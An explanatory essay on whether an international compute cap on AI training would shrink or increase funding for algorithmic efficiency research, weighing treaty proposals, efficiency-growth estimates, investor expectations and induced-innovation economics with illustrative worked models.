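# Would a Compute Cap on AI Training Cut or Boost the Funding of Algorithmic Efficiency Research?

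## What a compute cap restricts and why efficiency research matters to it

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation a developer may use to train a single AI model. Several groups that fear catastrophe from advanced AI want governments to build an international agreement around one. They focus on computation because the most capable models have generally taken the most of it to train, and because training on this scale needs thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can find and monitor. But developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computation, so a cap that blocks a given model this year may allow an equally capable one in three years. How fast that happens depends partly on research funding, and a cap would change both how much money AI firms have and what they want to spend it on.

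### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Training a model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until it does well on a large body of data. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Compute is the computing work that either one takes, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, or a million billion billion operations, cost around a million dollars in 2025.

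How capable a model is depends on both its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency, which is the amount of capability that each unit of training compute yields. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Efficiency research is any work, by people or by AI systems, that raises algorithmic efficiency. Better training data counts too, despite the word "algorithmic". Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which is the compute a run would have needed to reach the same capability with the methods of some starting year.

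Suppose a treaty sets a cap of 10^24 FLOP today and efficiency then triples every year.

| Years after the cap begins | Efficiency (today = 1) | Effective compute of the largest legal run | Cap that would keep effective compute at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 27 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then after three years a developer who complies with the cap can train a model that would need 27 times the cap with today's methods. In general, a cap of C with a yearly gain of g permits an effective compute of C × g^t after t years, so the result is very sensitive to g. If less research lowered the yearly gain from 3 to 2, the factor after three years would be 8 instead of 27. If more research raised the gain to 4, the factor would be 64.

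### What the proposals would cap

The strictest of the detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. Some models that were already public in 2025 took more compute to train than the main limit would allow, including DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at roughly 5 × 10^24.

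A compute cap limits FLOP, although the worry is about capability. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that a developer can estimate the compute of a run before starting it, while nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. Compute is only loosely related to danger, though, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the legal research institute LawAI, recommends a threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

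Other drafts set the limit much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four name a prohibited level of training compute. One is MIRI's, at 10^24. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the level at 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) both set it at 10^27. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the thousandfold gap between the strictest and loosest limits equals a little over six years of progress. At tenfold a year, it equals three.

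*Taking control* (2023), an early set of policy recommendations, proposed a global cap of 10^24 because ChatGPT's training compute was around that size. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) defined such a cap as a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed compute threshold.

Most of these caps restrict the training of new models and leave existing ones in use. MIRI's draft lets people keep running every model that predates the agreement, including those above the limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a similar regime, on the ground that today's systems are not catastrophically dangerous. Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure* applies the 10^27 limit to training runs and sets a separate speed limit, 10^20 FLOP per second, on running models. Under most of these rules, an AI firm could therefore keep selling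 the models it already has.

A cap binds a firm only if it prevents training the firm would otherwise do. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would bind any developer that wanted to train another DeepSeek-R1 from scratch, while a limit of 10^27 would bind only developers planning much larger runs. A cap on single runs doesn't limit the total compute a firm uses for research. Limiting that total would be a stricter rule. Some plans for slowing AI don't limit run size at all. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to let companies automate their AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

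### How fast efficiency grows

The figure of 3 in the example comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, on two standard text collections, to estimate that the compute needed for a set level of performance halves about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, which later writers round up to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* records that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4 in 2025.

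Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also with Ho as first author, gives three estimates, each by a different method. Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft, made the highest of the well-known estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks, then for each score level fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, collects these figures and adds its author's best guess.

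| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× after a later update of the data |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6×, 10× or 20×, depending on method | 2× to 50× for the main method |
| Scher | Catch-up to existing capability, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or about 60× (weighted mean) | Overall view 20×, from 2× to 200× |
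| Epoch AI | All training compute | 10× (a judgement) | 2× to 50× |

Estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the first long stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent improvement has come from post-training, including the training that makes models reason at length before they answer. Data also matters, and developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and often machine-written material. They also use distillation, in which a large model teaches a small one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's compute. An estimate that includes these methods will be far higher than one that doesn't.

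Scher's estimates are also limited as a guide to frontier progress because they measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Frontier progress is the gain in the best model achievable with a given amount of compute, and it is harder to observe. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, well below the largest existing runs, developers would at first be catching up with older models that they could still run and, unless the rules forbade it, learn from. The fast catch-up rate would apply during this period. Once the capped models matched the best of the old ones, developers would have no stronger model to learn from. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a known capability but doesn't produce a higher one, so the slower frontier rate would then be the better guide.

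The evidence is also poor. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and the trend lines through models of equal capability often rest on a handful of points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute, which naively implies a gain of 5^12 a year. Scher's estimates of the yearly gain ranged from about 2× to about 30,000×, depending on the score level. A critic suggested that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving his result. Scher removed them and got 44× and 16×, and the critic withdrew that objection but still doubted a method with so wide a spread. Parker Whitfill pointed out that one of Ho's statistical models assumes equally good software at every lab on any given date, and that dropping this assumption could slow the estimated growth by as much as a factor of nine.

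An efficiency gain of 3 times a year is probably too low to cover everything that now goes into training, and 60 times probably describes catch-up on benchmarks better than general progress. About 10 times seems the most defensible single estimate, though it is very uncertain. The estimate of 3 is still useful as a cautious case, because a cap that erodes quickly at that rate would also erode quickly at higher rates.

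### Why a fixed cap weakens

If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold each year, the largest legal run under a 10^24 FLOP cap would be equivalent to 10^25 FLOP at the original efficiency after one year, 10^26 after two and 10^27 after three. Legal runs under the strictest proposed cap would therefore reach the level of the loosest within three years. If efficiency improved 60-fold each year, they would reach it in less than two.

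Governments can offset gains in efficiency by lowering the cap over time. Koopmanschap, Barten and Barnett all say that the threshold has to come down as algorithms improve. The drafts mostly leave this to later decisions. MIRI's thresholds are open to modification, and Aguirre's are "adjustable as appropriate". To keep the same effect, the cap must shrink each year by the factor by which efficiency grows, as in the last column of the first table.

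Lowering a compute cap is easy, but each reduction makes it harder to enforce. MIRI's draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, a common type of AI processor, outside monitored facilities. Such a cluster would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the same 16 chips could do the equivalent training in about 243 days after one year and 27 days after three. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. Well before that, inspectors would lose the ability to detect larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres stay mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to conceal them, and that detection gets sharply worse below that size. Their figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it is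 hard to dispute that smaller sites are harder to detect.

A falling cap can therefore last only a limited time, which depends on how fast efficiency improves each year. If efficiency triples each year, a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls to match will reach 10^22, the level below which MIRI's draft requires no monitoring, in a little over four years. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, the cap will reach that level in two. Slowing efficiency research makes the cap last longer, which is why MIRI's draft would restrict the research as well as the compute.

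### Three ways a cap can reach the research

A cap could change the pace of efficiency research by changing how much firms fund it, if they expect to earn less or expect different investments to pay off. It could also cut experiment compute, which researchers use to test ideas rather than to do a product's final training run. A ceiling on all research compute would have this effect, though one on single runs would not necessarily.

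The last way a cap could affect efficiency research is by removing large runs to learn from. Some ideas prove useful only at scale. Others look good in small tests and fail in large ones, as Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) measured a related effect by comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM network. The transformer's advantage grew from 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to the scale of real models, the paper attributed 88% of the efficiency gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes: the move to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and quantity of data. Both changes help more as runs grow, and the compute budgets of notable models had been growing about fourfold a year.

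If that is right, part of the measured gain in efficiency was a by-product of increasingly large runs, and a cap would remove that part even if research budgets did not change. The evidence is suggestive at best. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale to which the conclusion applies, and did not test improvements in data. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities kept improving in a recent year in which training compute grew little.

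The funding question concerns the first channel. The other two matter here when they change the size of the first, since a dollar buys less research if the researcher has fewer chips or no large training run to study.

### Two opposed answers

A compute cap might reduce funding for efficiency research. Investors pay for AI research because they expect larger models to earn more. If a treaty forbids larger models, expected revenue would fall, and research budgets, pay and staff would fall too. But a cap might instead increase this funding, because a firm barred from using more compute can still use it more efficiently and would shift people and money to that work. This is an example of what economists call induced innovation, in which research turns toward saving an input that has become scarce or expensive.

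The two views describe different effects of a cap. The funding effect is the change in a firm's total research budget, and the redirection effect is the change in the share of that budget that goes to efficiency research. Spending on efficiency research is the budget multiplied by the share, so both effects can occur at once, and whether that spending rises or falls depends on their sizes. Economists measure such responses as elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. If research budgets have an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to expected revenue, a 10% fall in expected revenue cuts them by about 5%. Suppose a firm spends $100 million on research, including $20 million on efficiency, and a cap reduces the total to $60 million. The share going to efficiency must then rise from a fifth to a third to keep efficiency spending at $20 million.

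## The case that a cap would shrink the money for efficiency research

In the example above, a cap cut the firm's research budget by 40%. Anyone who expects a cap to slow efficiency research by shrinking budgets has to explain why they would shrink by close to that much. The explanation is a chain of causes that starts with the cap and ends with fewer people working on efficiency.

### From the cap to the research staff

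A binding cap limits the models a firm can build, so investors who had counted on revenue from larger ones lower their forecasts. The firm raises less money, and later has less revenue to reinvest. Its research budget shrinks, and so does the value of any shares its researchers hold as part of their pay. Some researchers leave, and the firm hires fewer replacements. With fewer people and fewer chips for experiments, efficiency improves more slowly. The models the cap still allows therefore improve more slowly and earn less than they would have, which shrinks the next research budget again.

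This could happen quickly, because the budgets of AI firms depend more on forecasts than on sales. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an economics study of how AI progress feeds on itself, note that investors' expectations finance most of what the labs spend. Forecasts can change in days. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company publishes before first selling shares to the public, on October 26. Some investors were then valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Anthropic had caused the fall by disclosing some of its finances at an investor event. A researcher paid half in shares would lose an eighth of her pay in a fall of that size, and a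 treaty that banned larger models would presumably be worse news.

Long contracts for computing make the problem worse. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity arrives, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported from the filing. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, by the account of Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. So this one contract would take about 55% of revenue at that level. Suppose a firm earns $100, owes $55 for chips and spends the other $45 on everything else. If revenue falls by $20 and the firm can't get out of the contract or resell the chips, it has to cut everything else by 44%, and salaries are part of everything else. (The same contract does leave the firm with chips it must pay for anyway,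 so experiments might suffer less than hiring.)

Cancelling the forbidden training runs wouldn't save enough to protect spending on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while experiments took the other 90%. If such a firm had to cut its research compute spending by 30%, dropping every final run would cover a third of the cut, and the rest would have to come from experiments. The estimate covers one company in one year, although Chinese firms' accounts suggest similar ratios.

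Competition could lower expected profits even if customers bought as much AI as before. *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Impacts post about what happens when a limit on training compute ends, mentions that a cap uses up the leading labs' head start. Followers reach the ceiling while the leaders can't move beyond it. Firms with equally good models then have to compete on price, which makes it harder to recover a large investment.

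### Who has argued it, and how firmly

The most direct statement of the argument comes from Steven Byrnes (2023), who thinks other considerations outweigh it. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* starts from his belief, which he doesn't defend there, that language models will probably never become transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically change the world. If so, the important work is in algorithms. He guessed that scaling and algorithmic progress currently trade off against each other, so measures against scaling would speed up algorithms. When a reader replied that a pause would also deprive researchers of better AI tools, Byrnes listed reasons why a pause could lead to more or less algorithmic progress. In one line of the "less" list, beginning with "maybe", he wrote that a pause might reduce AI profit that firms would otherwise reinvest in research. He concluded in the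 same discussion that a pause in scaling would probably lead to more algorithmic progress, though he didn't have great confidence. In June 2026 he wrote that he basically stood by the post.

Stein-Perlman was firmer. He listed several ways in which AI progress feeds on itself:

- AI products earn revenue, which lets firms spend more and gives them a reason to.
- The promise of better models attracts investment before the revenue arrives.
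- A lab that is making progress finds it easier to recruit researchers and to keep the ones it has.
- Exciting systems draw more people into the field.

He also allowed that frightening capabilities could put people off. But he judged these loops, together with others such as better research tools, to be "net positive for progress", and concluded that a lab held back for a while was less likely to catch up with where it would have been. His argument covers most of the chain, including the effect on talent, which applies even to researchers who don't care about money. But he was writing about AI progress as a whole, much of which comes from bigger training runs, so a loop that speeds up overall progress could still do little for efficiency research.

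In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero made a related point about taxes on the use of AI. He wrote that the feedback between revenue, investment and research is one of the drivers of capabilities, and that a policy that reduces revenue slows progress indirectly. He objected that caps on training runs don't directly control the speed of algorithmic progress, and recommended limits on research compute for that purpose. He added that a training cap might slow algorithmic progress anyway, because some ideas only work at scale rather than for lack of money.

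The first few steps of this argument appear in an official report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It estimates that next-generation training runs may cost $1–10 billion each, and notes that companies may sharply reduce their spending on scale if the investments fail to produce revenue. The report concludes that capability gains would then depend more on algorithmic progress. But algorithmic progress would account for a larger share of the gains even if it slowed, provided that scaling slowed more.

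None of these writers puts a number on any link.

### The loop in an economic model

Cunningham and colleagues model how AI progress can fund further research, but they don't supply the numbers. In their model, more capable AI produces more output, which can mean a country's GDP or a single firm's revenue. That output pays for more chips, which the firm uses for larger training runs, experiments, and running AI systems that help with research. The experiments and AI helpers raise efficiency, which makes AI more capable, and the cycle repeats. The paper describes such effects as "self-evidently already occurring" at the level of the firm.

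The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1% rise in capability raises revenue by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in revenue raises research spending by 0.6%, then a 1% rise in capability raises research spending by 0.3%. Each link takes the change that the link before it has passed on and multiplies it again. For the loop that runs through research compute, the formula in the paper amounts to

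strength = (a × b × c) / (1 − d)

Here a is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, b is the elasticity of revenue with respect to capability, and c is the elasticity of new efficiency gains with respect to research compute. The term d measures how much past gains help researchers find new ones. If new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, d is lower and the loop is weaker.

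The paper mainly examines when the combined strength of all the loops exceeds 1, the point above which AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and other outside inputs stayed fixed. The funding argument requires only a loop stronger than zero, because an initial cut in funding then eventually reduces efficiency by more than the cut would by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues don't model a cap. In their model, revenue pays for larger training runs, larger runs give better AI models, and better models earn more revenue. A binding cap would break this loop because firms couldn't buy a run above the limit at any price. They could still spend money on data, experiments and AI helpers, but they would lose one use for it, probably the one investors had most in mind, so an extra dollar put into an AI firm should return less than before.

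The model is less help with funding. In it, investment in compute rises one for one with output, an assumption that simplifies the mathematics but is one of the things a defender of the funding argument has to show. The number of human researchers is fixed from outside the model, so lower revenue can't reduce it, though the authors suggest that "output" could be read as a firm's budget for data, compute and researchers. They also left the economic loops out of their calibration, partly because they expect larger loops to be slower. They list a credible estimate of how labs' financing costs respond to changes in capability among the data they would like to have. The funding argument depends on a number very close to that one, and nobody has published such an estimate.

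### A worked example

Suppose a cap makes a firm's future models 10% less capable, on any chosen scale. How much efficiency research slows then depends on three elasticities: how revenue responds to capability, how the research budget responds to revenue, and how the pace of efficiency gains responds to the research budget. The values below are illustrative.

| Case | Revenue to capability | Budget to revenue | Pace to budget | Product | Effect on the pace of efficiency gains |
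|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every link fairly strong | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 4% slower |
| Budget barely responds | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5% slower |
| Revenue barely responds | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.4% slower |

In the second row, capability matters as much to revenue as before, and money matters as much to research, but the firm doesn't change its budget much when its prospects change, perhaps because it has plenty of cash. This alone reduces the effect by seven-eighths. To offset it, the product of the other two elasticities would have to be 4 instead of 0.5, which is hard to imagine.

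The difference is also large for a severe shock. Suppose the cap halves expected revenue. For changes this big, the elasticities work as exponents, so in the first row the pace falls to 0.5^(0.8 × 0.5), or 76% of what it was, and an efficiency gain of 3 times a year becomes about 2.3 times. After three years, the largest legal training run under a fixed cap has about 12 times the effective compute it had at the start, instead of 27 times. With the weak budget link, the yearly gain is still 2.9 times, and the figure after three years is 24 times. Only the first slowdown would give a treaty noticeably more time.

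### Whether investors expect the cap to last

The argument so far assumes that investors expect the cap to last. A firm's price depends on its profits over many years, so a cap that everybody expects to disappear soon can't reduce that price by much. Suppose a firm expects the same profit every year, and its investors discount future profits at 15% a year. Suppose also that the cap lowers profit by 40% while it is in force, and that profit recovers immediately afterward.

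| What investors believe | Fall in the firm's value |
|---|---|
| The cap is permanent | 40% |
| It lasts ten years | 30% |
| It lasts five years | 20% |
| It lasts two years | 10% |
| It lasts one year for certain, then has a one-in-five chance of collapsing each year | 17% |

These numbers are also illustrative, and they probably overstate the effect of a short cap on an AI firm, because investors expect most of the profit to come after the cap would have ended. But profit might not recover at once, and a firm that needs to raise money during the two bad years could be in serious trouble even if its long-run prospects were fine.

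Investors would have reasons to doubt that a cap would last. Stein-Perlman lists ways a cap on training compute could end suddenly. The government could let it expire, or repeal it after attitudes change or a rival country does something unexpected, and a court could find it illegal. Labs might also evade it. He calls a sudden end "plausible but far from inevitable". His list is mostly about national policy. An international treaty would presumably be harder to repeal but easier for a government to abandon in a crisis.

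If firms believe the cap will lapse, they have a reason to keep funding efficiency research, since whatever they learn will apply to much larger runs once the limit is gone. Calero argues that better algorithms and cheaper chips would then raise the expected return on a training run, and investment would rise with it. This is the problem of the overhang, the gap between what firms are allowed to train and what they could train without the limit.

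Calero also thinks that a long restriction would have different effects from a short one. During a six-month pause, algorithms and chips would keep improving. Five years of caps on research compute would reduce demand for chips, and because chip makers improve largely by producing chips in large numbers, hardware progress would slow as well. He calls this overhang decay. He is unsure of it, partly because AI firms are currently short of chips and demand might not fall below supply. His argument concerns hardware, but something similar could apply to research teams, since firms will more readily keep a team together through six months of reduced funding than through five years of it.

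If so, expectations about the cap would tend to be self-fulfilling. When investors think a cap will hold, they withdraw money, efficiency improves more slowly, and the cap becomes easier to enforce. When they think it will fail, research continues, and the overhang and the temptation to break the rules both grow, as Calero points out. A government that wanted the cap to reduce funding would therefore have to convince investors it would hold before there was any record of enforcement. But a cap that investors believe in also gives firms the clearest reason to look for algorithms that do well in small runs.

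### Where the chain is weakest

A cap might not reduce revenue much, because most of the proposed caps let firms go on selling the models they have. Anthropic's $16.8 billion in a single quarter came from models that already existed. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence on how much a given improvement in capability adds to economic output. Investors may well be paying for models that don't exist yet, but anyone making this case has to show how much of the revenue they expect depends on training larger ones.

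It is also uncertain whether firms would cut research if their prospects got worse. Stein-Perlman doubted that labs were short of money, but he said so in a footnote to a post that uses GPT-4 as its standard of comparison, and AI firms have taken on far larger bills since then. Even so, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion on hand, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. He also puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so it has less money to spare than those figures suggest. Researchers can study other industries to see how fast research budgets follow expected returns and how long cash can delay a cut.

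The argument also tends to confuse a fall in pay with a fall in headcount. If an international cap hits every AI firm at once, a researcher whose pay is cut by 30% may find no other lab that offers more, so firms could keep most of the same people for less money. Whether researchers would stay depends on what they could earn in other work and how much they want to remain in a field that the law has made less exciting.

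Each step in this argument concerns the total budget. A cap could also redirect money within that budget, and a larger share for efficiency research could make up for a smaller total. That would fit Byrnes's guess that limits on scaling speed up algorithms.

Finally, headcount may be a poorer guide to the pace of research than it used to be. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI systems can replace some of the researchers who leave, we need to know how much progress a smaller budget can still fund when more of it is spent on chips than on salaries.

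## The case that firms would move money into efficiency research

Suppose an AI firm had planned a training run a thousand times larger than a new treaty allows. Its customers would still pay for a better model, and its competitors would still be trying to build one. The firm couldn't use more training compute, so it could only improve its model by raising algorithmic efficiency. People who expect a cap to speed up efficiency research think this need would add more funding than a fall in expected revenue would remove.

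### Why spending might rise

The cap would free almost all of the money that the firm had set aside for the run. A run at the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP, would cost about a million dollars, while the International AI Safety Report expects a next-generation run to cost $1–10 billion. But if final runs take only 10% of research compute, as in the estimate for OpenAI, moving all the money from final runs to experiments would raise spending on experiments by only 11%. The cap would probably free more than that, because some experiments exist only to prepare for the giant run.

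Byrnes gave further reasons in the comments under his post. If nobody can train a larger model, reaching the cutting edge costs less, so a wider range of researchers and companies can do it. They also compete more narrowly on algorithms, since the top benchmark scores go to the best algorithms instead of the most scaled-up ones. He also thought that doing many runs the size of GPT-4's or larger might distract from algorithmic work.

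Newcomers could save a great deal. At 2025 prices, the compute for a final run at 10^24 FLOP, plus nine times as much for experiments, would cost about $10 million. Salaries and data would add to that, but many start-ups could raise that kind of money and hardly any could raise $10 billion. Newcomers would also bring money from outside the budgets of today's labs, so total spending on efficiency research could rise even if every existing lab cut its own. But their investors would have to believe that they could make a profit in a crowded market.

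One reader of Stein-Perlman's post on overhang argued that labs find the easy efficiency gains anyway, but put little effort into harder ones while compute is growing quickly, because working out how to get any benefit from the next, much larger cluster is more valuable. If compute stopped growing, the harder gains would become the best thing to work on. The reader worried that some of the resulting techniques would also work at large scale, so AI could end up more capable after a pause in scaling than it would have been without one. The reader held this view only weakly.

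### What economists have argued about scarcity

The British economist John Hicks wrote in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "a spur to invention", and that the inventions will tend to save whichever input has become more expensive. If wages rise and the price of machinery doesn't, inventors should look for ways to use less labour. Economists have since applied this theory, known as induced innovation, to energy as well as labour.

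Unlike a rise in wages, a compute cap makes an input scarce without making it expensive to buy. Chips might even get cheaper if firms ordered fewer of them. The cap instead raises what economists call the shadow price of compute, the amount a firm would pay for permission to use one more unit in its training run. A cap-and-trade scheme, in which firms buy and sell allowances, would turn this into an actual price. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proves that rational firms in a model of such a scheme use fewer FLOP than they would without it. But a firm can use fewer FLOP just by training a smaller model, without inventing anything, so this proof does not establish Hicks's claim about research.

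The Australian economist W. E. G. Salter disputed Hicks's argument in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960). He objected that a firm wants to reduce its total costs and doesn't care which cost it reduces. When wages rise, saving a dollar of machinery is still worth as much as saving a dollar of labour, so firms have no reason to concentrate on saving labour unless labour-saving techniques are easier to find.

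Salter's objection applies to AI firms too, since a capped firm wants profit and has other ways to get it. It could make its models cheaper to run, build better products around them, or train specialised models for particular customers. Stein-Perlman mentioned that labs barred from larger runs might turn to products, and move on to algorithms only after using up the easy product improvements, though he doubted that labs face much of a trade-off between products and powerful models. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, expected that if compute growth slowed, gains in hardware and algorithms would make up for some of the slowdown but probably not all of it. It also expected researchers to turn to more specific applications, as with AlphaFold, which made great progress on an old problem in biology without record amounts of compute.

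The objection is weaker against a cap than against higher wages. An employer can always hire another worker at the going rate, but a capped firm can't buy more compute for its run at any price, and saving on salaries doesn't get it a better model. However, a cap also leaves much less compute to save. Suppose a firm would have trained a model with 10^27 FLOP for about $1 billion. A technique that saves 10% of the compute is worth about $100 million. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the run costs about $1 million, so the same technique saves about $100,000 at market prices. If the shadow price of compute is 50 times the market price, the technique is worth about $5 million. The shadow price would have to be 1,000 times the market price for the technique to be worth as much as it was without the cap.

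Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, built a general theory around these opposing forces in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). Scarcity raises the price of what the scarce input produces, which makes it more rewarding to improve that input. He called this the price effect. Scarcity also means that there is less of the input to use an improvement with, which makes the improvement less rewarding. This is the market-size effect. Which one is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily users can replace one input with another. With existing technology held fixed, the reward for improving compute relative to the reward for improving other inputs is proportional to

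(compute / other inputs)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If σ is 0.5, so that other inputs are poor substitutes for compute, halving the compute doubles the relative reward for research that makes compute go further. If σ is 1, the reward doesn't change, and if σ is 2, it falls by 29%. So Hicks's prediction holds when the scarce input is hard to replace. This is plausibly true of training compute, although good data can replace some of it.

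The formula gives only a relative reward, so it can help predict the redirection effect but not whether total research rises or falls. Acemoglu studied the total in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010). He showed that scarce labour encourages new technology if the technology lowers the value of an additional worker, and discourages it if the technology raises that value. He found that technology can lower that value under plausible conditions, but doesn't in many standard models of economic growth.

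For a compute cap, the corresponding question is whether a better algorithm makes an additional unit of training compute more or less valuable. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post drafted in 2023, makes an argument that fits "more valuable". It argues that a pause in large training runs would reduce demand for nearly all the inputs to more capable AI. Firms would invest less in both research and chips, and fewer people would enter the field. However, the post doesn't discuss efficiency research separately or support its claim about demand with data.

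### One firm under a cap

A small model gives the exact condition. Let t be the logarithm of a firm's training compute and a the logarithm of its algorithmic efficiency, so that a + t is the logarithm of effective compute. The resulting model is worth V(a + t) to the firm, and the research needed to reach efficiency a costs r(a). The cap fixes t, and the firm chooses a to make V(a + t) − r(a) as large as possible. It will therefore keep doing research until the next small gain in efficiency is worth just what it costs:

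V'(a + t) = r'(a)

Here V' is the value added by a small increase in (the logarithm of) effective compute, and r' is the cost of a small increase in a. To see what happens when the cap changes, differentiate both sides with respect to t and rearrange:

da/dt = V'' / (r'' − V'')

V'' and r'' are the rates at which V' and r' change. The denominator has to be positive, because otherwise the firm could do better by choosing some other a. The whole expression therefore has the same sign as V''. If V is concave, so that each further gain in effective compute is worth less than the last, V'' is negative and a tighter cap leads to more efficiency, whereas if V is convex, each gain is worth more than the last and a tighter cap leads to less.

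In this example, which uses invented numbers, a and t measure efficiency gains and compute growth in factors of ten, so a = 1 is a tenfold gain in efficiency. Research costs 3a² billion dollars. Without a cap, the firm would use 100 times its present compute (t = 2). With the cap, its compute stays at the present level (t = 0). Under every value function in the table, the firm without a cap would spend $3 billion on a tenfold efficiency gain.

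| Shape of V | V' at x = a + t, in $ billion per tenfold gain | Efficiency gain under the cap | Research spending under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | 12 − 2x | 32× | $6.75 billion |
| Straight line | 6 | 10× | $3 billion |
| Convex | 3 + x | 4× | $1.1 billion |

In the concave case the firm more than doubles its research spending, but the cap still holds effective compute to 32 times its present level instead of 1,000 times. More generally, as long as each gain in efficiency costs more than the last, additional research makes up for only part of the lost compute.

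Concavity is a stricter condition than it sounds, because the model measures effective compute in logarithms. If every tenfold increase in effective compute raised an AI model's value by 26%, most people would call the returns steeply diminishing, yet V would be convex and the cap would reduce research. A model worth $100 billion would be worth $126 billion after one tenfold increase and $159 billion after another, so the first would add $26 billion and the second $33 billion. For a cap to encourage research, each tenfold increase has to add fewer dollars than the one before. This could happen if existing models already met most of customers' needs, but not if the next tenfold increase let AI do whole jobs that it can't do now.

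The same condition determines whether better algorithms lead firms to spend more or less on compute. If V is convex, a gain in efficiency makes extra compute more valuable, so the firm buys more of it. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, the answer depends on whether the current approach to AI is nearing limits in the economic value it can generate. If it is, better algorithms make compute less important economically. In this model, people who think better algorithms increase demand for compute should therefore expect a cap to reduce efficiency research, unless they have some further argument. A cap should increase that research if, as others thought, cheap and efficient models lead to fewer chip sales.

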